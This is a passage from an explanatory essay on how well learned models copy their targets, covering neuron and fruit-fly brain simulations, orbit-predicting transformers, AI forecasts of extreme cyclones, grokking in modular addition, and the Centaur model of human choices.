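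Other engineers have focused on increasing the number of neurons. SpiNNaker2 is designed to have up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish has, though this total doesn't measure how much of each neuron the hardware copies.

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how large an artificial neural network must be to reproduce the behaviour of one neuron. Their target was itself a simulation, a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the cortex. They gave the cell model many patterns of synaptic input and trained the network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* quotes a report that the network needed at least five layers to reach 99 per cent accuracy. That percentage can mislead, because a neuron that fires five times a second is silent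 for 99.5 per cent of milliseconds, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right even more often. The researchers therefore measured how well their network separated the milliseconds with a spike from those without.

The network also did well on inputs quite unlike its training data. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, NMDA, from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it. Both sides can use this result. One kind of molecule accounted for much of the difficulty of imitating the cell, as Chirimuuta would expect, but a network with no molecules in it reproduced the effect on the spikes.

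Needing a thousand artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron may not mean that the biological neuron is worth a thousand artificial ones. A comment on *It takes 5 layers* suggests trying the reverse, since simulating one artificial neuron with models of biological ones might also take a great many. If so, the figure of a thousand would partly reflect how hard it is to make one kind of device behave like another.

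A much simpler copy may be enough for a limited range of inputs. *Model reduction as interpretability* describes simplifying highly detailed neuron models for a single condition, the passive touch of a whisker in an anaesthetised animal. The simplified models are not guaranteed to work for an animal that is awake and exploring.

A 2026 study seems at first to contradict Beniaguev and colleagues. According to the summary *Simple Input–Output Dependencies Explain Neuronal Activity* (2026), a formula equivalent to one artificial neuron explained over 90 per cent of the variability of neurons in a mouse's hippocampus and 91 per cent in its visual cortex. For a typical neuron in the visual cortex, the formula needed the activity of only 108 of the 11,445 recorded neurons. On this basis, Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) describes neurons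 as simple on-off switches.

Beniaguev and colleagues predicted the exact timing of spikes from the inputs at each synapse, while the newer study predicted a neuron's activity from that of other neurons in the same recording. Those neurons may be good predictors without being connected to it, for example because they respond to the same sights, so the formula could be very accurate without describing how the cell works. The formula was less successful in the roundworm *C. elegans*, where it explained 62 per cent of the variability.

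### A fly's brain from its wiring diagram

Many simple neurons might still behave like a brain if they had the right connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried this with the *connectome* of an adult fruit fly, a map of the neurons in its central brain and the synapses between them. Their program contains about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron obeys the same equation:

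d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

Here *v* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, *V* is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *T* is 20 milliseconds. The term *g* is the combined input from other neurons. When one of them fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one, and then decays within a few milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers chose only the 0.275-millivolt value themselves. They took the others from earlier work and did not train the program on any behaviour.

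Shiu and colleagues began with feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of it. MN9 fired in every run when the researchers switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they also randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring.

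To compare the program with living flies, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in genetically altered flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The program had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those did produce movement. The program was right about 101 of the 106 types, though always predicting no movement would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, the program was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding these 106.

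The more impressive predictions were about things nobody knew. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. In the program, these neurons made MN9 less active but did not stop it from responding to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both effects. In a separate circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect to the same cell, one by 103 synapses and the other by 78. The program correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell. The synapse counts alone would not have revealed such a large difference.

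The program wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not move the proboscis, probably because simulated neurons are silent unless something excites them. In such a simulation, activating a neuron that inhibits others has no effect when there is no activity to inhibit. The program also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the program leaves out. When they disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in the Usnea cells, feeding was impaired, as it is when the cells are silent.

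The program also omits the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them and internal states such as hunger. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn. It has no body, so the researchers switch on taste neurons by hand and treat the firing of MN9 as a movement. They chose feeding partly because the whole circuit lies within the mapped brain, whereas many other actions depend on neurons that run down towards the body and are only partly mapped. Even so, other researchers have used the program to identify neurons that control walking.

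The fly program models a whole brain, but it falls well short of *whole-brain emulation*, which would reproduce an entire brain's activity closely enough for the copy to do everything the original does. A complete wiring diagram is not enough for that. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet Chirimuuta notes that it is still not obvious how they combine to produce the worm's movements. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings showing that the worm's wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads, because some signals travel outside the synapses. Adding every known detail has not reliably solved the problem either. Chirimuuta criticises the ill-fated Human Brain Project, a billion-euro attempt to simulate a mammal's cortex on a supercomputer, for not trying hard enough to separate the details that mattered from those that didn't. The fly program left out nearly everything except the wiring,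 which was mostly enough for two well-chosen circuits.

### A mouse's visual cortex from recordings

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) predicted neural activity without a wiring diagram. They recorded about 66,000 neurons in the visual areas of eight mice during more than 900 minutes of natural video. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and from the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Most of the network is a shared core, which learns features of the video that help predict neurons in all eight mice. For a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the smaller parts around it.

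They scored predictions by their correlation with the recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same video. With the shared core, the typical score for each of four new mice passed 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recordings from that mouse, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for roughly 42 per cent of the repeatable variation in a neuron's activity, since that share is about the square of the score.

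The researchers also tested the network on kinds of images it had not been trained on, including still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. For the drifting stripes, models with the shared core passed 0.55 after only 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while the others again needed more than an hour. This is real extrapolation, but to conditions only moderately different from those in training. Natural videos are full of moving edges, so the stripes shared features with the training videos. The new mice were also the same species and watched the same sort of screen, and the model needed some recordings from each of them before it could make predictions.

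Wang and colleagues found that what the network had learned about a neuron could help identify its anatomical type. In related studies, it helped predict the shape of a neuron's dendrites and which neurons had synapses between them. None of this information was in the videos. Neurons with different shapes and connections tend to respond differently, so a good description of their responses contains clues about their anatomy. The predictions therefore don't show that the network contains dendrites or synapses in some hidden form.

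Silencing a neuron shows how the mouse network differs from the fly program. In the fly program, each simulated neuron stands for one cell and acts on the others through that cell's connections, so a researcher can turn it off, see what happens to MN9 and then try the same thing in a fly. In the mouse network, the recorded neurons appear only as outputs, so deleting one doesn't change the predictions for the others, whereas silencing a real neuron may affect its neighbours. The mouse network therefore imitates the activity of the visual cortex well, even for unfamiliar images, while the fly program simulates part of the mechanism that produces a fly's behaviour.

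The imitation is better for some purposes. The mouse network predicts how thousands of individual neurons respond to a changing scene, while Shiu and colleagues warn that their program's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. But the mouse network leaves out most of the animal. It takes running and pupil size as inputs rather than generating them. Once trained, it does not change with more video, so it could not copy a mouse that learned to associate stripes with food. Hormones can affect its predictions only through its inputs, such as pupil size.

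### What better copies would leave open

Neither model comes close to the fine-grained organisation that Chalmers's argument requires, so he would not have to credit either one with experience. A program with all the missing detail would still differ from the brain full of chips, because one computer would be doing the work of every neuron. Chalmers tries to connect the two cases with another series of replacements, in which a tiny person first takes over from each neuron. These people then gradually take over one another's jobs, leaving written records of each neuron's state, until one of them does everything. The result resembles Searle's Chinese room, and Chalmers thinks it would have experiences, though they would not belong to the person doing the work.

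People who accept the chips can reasonably stop before this point. Brinz would say that the parts no longer act directly on one another, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even someone who regards the mind as a computation may think it has to be analogue. Pelczar goes further than Chalmers, using a version of the story about the switch to argue that only the brain's inputs and outputs matter, so that even an enormous set of spreadsheets, a relative of Block's table, could have a mind like ours. The replacement argument alone evidently doesn't settle how much of the brain's inner workings a copy must preserve.

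Better experiments would not settle whether switching from neurons to chips changes conscious experience. Chalmers suggests that surgeons could in principle install the chips and a switch in his own head so that he could observe and report what happened. But if the chips worked as intended, they would preserve everything in his brain that leads to a report, so he would say that the apple still looked red whether or not his experience had changed.

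## Learned models of orbits, cyclones and addition outside their training data

A learned model can match its target closely within its training range and still have the wrong rule, as a curve through three points shows. By Newton's law of gravitation, the sun's pull on a planet is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. Suppose someone who doesn't know the law measures the pull at *r* = 1, 1.5 and 2, in convenient units, and gets 1, 0.444 and 0.25. Exactly one quadratic passes through all three points:

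*q*(*r*) = 0.722*r*² − 2.917*r* + 3.194

| Distance *r* | True value, 1/*r*² | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.640 | 0.677 |
| 1.75 | 0.327 | 0.302 |
| 2.5 | 0.160 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 3.08 |

Between *r* = 1 and *r* = 2 the quadratic is off by less than 8 per cent, which someone with rough instruments might not notice. Just beyond *r* = 2 it begins to rise, as if the sun pulled harder on more distant planets, and at *r* = 4 it is about 49 times the true value. More measurements between 1 and 2 would expose the small errors there. A polynomial with more terms could remove those errors, but it would still go wrong further out.

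If the person instead assumes that the pull has the form *k*/*r*ⁿ, the measurements at 1 and 2 are enough to give *k* = 1 and *n* = 2, and the formula is right at every distance. The extra success comes from the assumption, since the data are the same. In machine learning, an *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A person with the quadratic has learned the outputs roughly and over a limited range, while a person with 1/*r*² has learned the rule that produces them.

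### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these a neural network learns from the orbits of planets. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict a planet's next position from its previous ones. In solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

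Johannes Kepler was in a similar position in the seventeenth century. He knew that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, so he could predict their positions very well, but he could not explain the ellipses. Newton's law explains them and applies to other problems, such as calculating the force on a planet.

Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network a few examples of a new task, reasoning that what a learner concludes from a few examples depends on what it has already learned. They trained the network further on the true forces at 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other positions badly.

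They then repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The correct formula is *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. From five samples of predictions the program found five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts a force from the two most similar known cases. The search program then found Newton's law every time.

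Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on task-specific shortcuts rather than a single law. They write that it behaves "as if it constructs different laws for each sample."

However, the network probably doesn't contain five laws matching the five formulas. A program made to fit a formula to poor predictions will produce one whether or not the network uses it, and a different sample of errors will lead to a different formula. The experiment is better evidence that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law.

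The task was also harder than it looks, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have learned the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each system in the test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses. The resulting formula, *m*₁/*e*ʳ, at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

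Their experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what a network may learn instead. Several kinds of network trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got the colour of some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned roughly as much about the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

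### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic problem inside the orbit network. It had learned only roughly which positions are close together, and a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without reliable distances. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label. The labels started out unrelated, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to calculate positions from the network's internal numbers, they recovered about 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

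They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates instead of labels. They also added small random errors to the training positions, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. A calculation from Newton's law needs only two:

*x*ₙ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁ + *a*Δ*t*²

Here *x*ₙ is the planet's current position, *x*ₙ₋₁ is its previous position, Δ*t* is the time between them, and *a* is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position.

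When a network could use only two positions, the researchers could predict 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force from its internal numbers, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions. When it could use a hundred positions, the figures were about 90 per cent for the force and 99.8 per cent for the ellipse. The restricted network seemed to be calculating forces, as Newton would have done, and the other seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

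The network that fitted ellipses predicted better over many steps, because an error in one position matters less when the prediction is based on a hundred. Anyone who judged the networks by their predictions would therefore have preferred the one that did not use Newton's law.

This result also complicates Vafa and colleagues' conclusion, because a network that has not learned Newton's law may still have learned a rule with a narrower range. Every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data was an ellipse, so Kepler's rule was correct for all of them. That rule would fail if a second star passed close by, whereas a calculation based on forces could include the second star's pull. Liu and colleagues expect a network that computes forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Even such a network would probably need more training to deal with a heavier sun, because all the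 suns in their data had the same mass.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Researchers can test how well a weather model extrapolates by removing extreme events from its training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the process to forecast further. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the historical record.

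The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Lower pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone means a stronger storm. Sun and colleagues prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- **Full:** all the data.
- **No strong storms:** nothing from times when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly excludes storms of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data.
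- **Random removal:** a quarter of the data removed at random, but with every strong storm kept.
- **No strong Pacific storms:** strong storms removed only from the western Pacific.
- **No strong Atlantic storms:** strong storms removed only from the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

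The networks trained on the full data predicted the strengthening of these storms fairly well, although their predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained with data removed at random did about as well, so having less data was not itself a problem. The networks trained without strong tropical storms did much worse. The pressure in their typical forecasts barely fell below 980 hectopascals, and if a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than the tropical storms in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, but all of these networks' forecasts showed it weakening at first.

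A forecaster would have seen no warning in these networks' ordinary scores, because they predicted everyday weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks did.

The networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean did considerably better there. They forecast that every storm in the test would strengthen, and often predicted pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the networks trained without strong Pacific storms matched those trained on the full data. They had presumably learned from similar storms in other oceans.

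The similarity had to go beyond low pressure. The data without strong tropical storms still included many low-pressure storms from cooler latitudes, but these did not help. Such storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs mainly from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, and the two kinds have different wind patterns.

An event can therefore be outside the training range for its own region but similar to events elsewhere in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes two AI models that forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead. The rainfall was about twice the maximum for that region in the training data, but the data included similar events from other regions.

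Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical rule. Some distance above the ground, the air circling a cyclone approximately satisfies

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure, which meteorologists calculate from gravity, *g*, and the slope of a surface of equal pressure at height *Z*. The right side combines the outward effect of circling at speed *V* and distance *r* from the centre with the effect of the Earth's rotation, *f*. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even those from the networks with full data.

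The networks with full data forecast Category 5 storms fairly well even though they broke one of the main rules that such storms follow. The other networks broke the rule about as badly, so Sun and colleagues think that those networks failed mainly because of the missing examples, and that forcing a network to obey the rule might not be enough to correct the failure.

### Weather models that solve equations

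A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each cell changes. A simulated storm drenches nobody, as Searle said, but the model's equations apply to a record storm in the same way as to a mild one. Physics-based models also have weaknesses outside familiar conditions, partly because individual clouds are often smaller than the cells and modellers represent them with approximate formulas adjusted to fit past weather.

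*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre. The AI models were mostly better across all the weather of 2020. But HRES was better at almost every forecast length when the weather broke a local record for heat, cold or wind. The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models have a general problem with extrapolation.

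*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence of AI models failing to extrapolate is weaker than it looks. Each model produces a single forecast, and training usually rewards it for predicting the average of what might happen. Suppose a day's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees. The model should then forecast 41. If we later examine only the days that reached 44, that forecast will always be 3 degrees too low. Choosing days because they turned out extreme can therefore make a model that predicts the average correctly look as if it can't extrapolate.

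To address a related problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observed weather, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. Sun and colleagues' experiment largely avoids the objection because their networks were all trained by the same method and tested on the same storms. Only those trained without strong tropical storms failed so badly.

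Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four newer AI models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of an average, with the European centre's physics-based equivalent on the weather of 2022. The AI models did better for heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and margin. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based model predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and in longer forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also reports an advantage for such models on heat records.

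Correct equations evidently don't guarantee the better forecast. But a record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another, so these successes may depend on similar weather elsewhere in the training data, as the Dubai forecast did. They don't show how well the new models would forecast weather that has no precedent anywhere.

The newest models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one AI model forecast storm position better than the physics-based model for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. The AI model still underestimated wind speeds, but it reproduced the tendency of stronger winds to accompany lower pressure, with a correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not prove the model has learned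 a physical mechanism. Matching this correlation is also a looser requirement than satisfying the balance that Sun and colleagues tested at each distance from the centre.

The weak winds may be fairly easy to correct. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a simple correction to another AI model, which made its forecasts of cyclone intensity competitive with the best in operational use. But a correction fitted to past storms could have the same difficulty with unprecedented ones.

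*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a different kind of model, which generates plausible rainstorms. Its developers kept the most extreme storms out of the training data, and it still generated many storms in the excluded range. This is evidence against the general claim that learned models cannot go beyond their examples. But generating storms that could happen is easier than forecasting how a particular storm will develop.

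*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models generally depend on physics-based models for both training data and the starting conditions of each forecast. FourCastNet learned partly from a simulation, much as the violin network VIOLET learned partly from software violins.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have identified in detail a rule that small networks learned for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and the count returns to 0 at 113.

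The full table contains 12,769 sums (113 × 113). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

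Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network was adding. To add *a* and *b*, it does the following:

1. It converts each number into an angle by multiplying it by *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
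3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer scores 1, the maximum, because turning forward by *a* and *b* and back by *c* returns to the starting point.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A single value of *k* would leave too little difference between the scores of some answers. For the sum 55 + 71, with *k* = 14, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. If all five values of *k* count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 21 scores about 1.4.

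The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the parts that corresponded to the five values reduced its performance to chance, while removing the rest slightly improved it. The network was therefore using the procedure, and the remnants of memorised answers slightly worsened its performance.

This is a more limited success than forecasting an unprecedented cyclone. Every number in the table can appear in many training sums, so the unseen sums were new combinations of numbers used in training. The network also cannot take 150 as an input, and would need retraining for a loop of a different size. But within the table it has learned the rule and not just the outputs, since it had no stored answers for almost 9,000 of the sums.

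### When networks find the rule

Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its training sums and then changed method because its training included *weight decay*, which constantly pushes a network's internal numbers towards zero. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger numbers than using one procedure that covers them all. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not make the delayed switch. With enough training data, the networks improved on the training sums and on unseen sums at the same time.

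*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes this as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one. The explanation correctly predicted that researchers could reverse grokking by continuing to train a successful network on far fewer examples. Memorising then becomes the more efficient method again, and the network goes back to it.

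A network is therefore more likely to learn a general rule when the rule is simpler for it than separate answers and when the examples require it. In Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, which rule the network learned also depended on how it received positions and how many it could use. Othello networks could predict legal moves without an exact board, so their training did little to make them learn one. Larger models can do arithmetic without a single general rule. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and others, which found that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that each help with some numbers.

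Accuracy alone may not show which of these a network has learned. Nanda and colleagues' network remained poor at the unseen sums between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, but when they tracked the five values of *k* inside it, they saw the general procedure gradually forming. Its accuracy on those sums improved sharply only later, as it lost its memorised answers.

Two networks can even learn different general procedures for the same task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), some transformers do modular addition with a "Clock" method, which resembles how people read a clock, and others use a less familiar "Pizza" method. Both methods give the right answers, so researchers had to look inside the networks to tell which one each used.

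Examining a network's internals can also mislead. Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple formula for calculating some quantity, such as a force, from a network's internal numbers. Vafa and colleagues warn that a network may not use the information a probe finds in it. Nanda and colleagues addressed this worry by removing parts of their network and observing what failed. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their evidence that one network uses forces and another uses ellipses is weaker. They could strengthen it by altering the internal numbers for force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

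*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the addition network as moving from memorising to "principled understanding". That description is reasonable if understanding means having one principle that covers all the cases, but it does not answer Searle, who would point out that nothing in the network connects "13" with thirteen of anything.

The method is also hard to apply to bigger systems. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network with one task, and Liu and colleagues had to know in advance what to look for. If Liu and colleagues had probed only for forces, they would have found a mediocre match in the network that could use a hundred positions, and might have mistaken its representation of ellipses for a patchwork.

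## Models trained to predict human choices

Physicists can check a learned model of orbits against equations, but psychologists have no agreed equations for what a person will choose next. They usually test a model of human choice by comparing its predictions with the choices of more people. The best-known recent model of this kind is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025).

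### Ten million choices

Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments and rewrote it in plain English. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between imaginary slot machines that pay out at different rates. Others test memory, planning or category learning.

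The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They kept those numbers fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input **X** by a table of numbers **W**, the same layer of Centaur calculates

**XW** + *α***XL**₁**L**₂

Here **L**₁ and **L**₂ are two much smaller tables that training adjusts, and *α* sets how much weight they get. During training, the model went through the transcripts once and predicted each response. Training adjusted the tables using only errors in predicting people's responses, so Centaur learned to predict what people do and not how experimenters word their instructions.

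The researchers measured fit by averaging −ln *p* over all the choices, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of two options a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, since *e*^−0.44 is about 0.64.

### New people, stories and tasks

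Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tried Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the scores, with the equivalent probabilities in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
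| New task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New type of task | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. For the new story, the researchers used a game in which a player's first choice usually leads to a particular place, and a second choice there may bring a reward. Psych-101 included a version with spaceships and planets, and the test version had magic carpets. The new structure was a game with three slot machines, which fell between the games Centaur had trained on, with two machines and with more than three. The new type of task was logical reasoning. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but still gave them a low probability.

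The specialised models were at some disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used the same settings for everybody. In the three-machine game, the model's settings came from a game with two machines, which may explain why it did so badly.

A later study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim that Centaur generalises. It presents a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 26 million responses from 208,000 people. On tasks that Centaur had not trained on, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it came from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The gain is modest, but hard to explain if Centaur had only memorised its training experiments.

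### Removing the instructions

Centaur might predict choices well without using what the experiment is about. People tend to repeat themselves, so someone's earlier key presses help predict the next one. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a description of the task. They also found that it did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

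Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

- **No instructions:** they kept only the record of what the person saw and did.
- **Only key presses:** they removed everything except the choices themselves.
- **Misleading instructions:** they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.

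Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones, and on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But every change made its predictions significantly worse, so it was using some of the information they removed.

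The misleading order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript still showed a real person who had pressed other keys besides J. Someone guessing that person's next move from the transcript would sensibly expect them to go on ignoring the order. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes the related point that Centaur is reading a story about someone in an experiment, rather than taking part in one itself. On that view, all 160 experiments give Centaur the same task, continuing the story. This answers Liu and Ding's charge of disobedience, but it also undermines the idea that Centaur does 160 different things, as a human participant does.

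Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they measured how much of a model's advantage over blind guessing remained after each change to the text the models were given. Removing the instructions left 84 per cent of the advantage. When they also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than blind guessing. The models did worse still when given only a minimal instruction and the earlier choices.

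So these models depended on the details of the experiment much more than on its instructions. Earlier choices may still contain useful information despite the scores below chance, because the models had never seen such vague transcripts in training, and a model trained on them might have done better. The result also comes from Oh and Gobet's models, not from Centaur, and the largest of their models has a fifth as many parameters as Centaur.

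The same study shows that testing models within their training range can reveal little about the differences between them. When predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the larger models were clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models did better than the best model that had not been trained on human choices.

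### Letting Centaur play alone

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time and is given the person's actual earlier choices each time. This can hide a serious fault. Suppose someone presses the left key 55 times and then, when the left machine stops paying, presses the right key 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule had to play the game by itself, starting with the left key, it would keep pressing left forever, even after the left machine stopped paying.

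Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself in three experiments. In one, a player has four compulsory tries on two slot machines, then either one or six free choices between them. Centaur's average reward was 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran the same experiment and looked at the pattern of choices. People with six choices left explore more than people with one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not show this difference. Centaur could earn a similar average reward to people while choosing differently, but the two papers' findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

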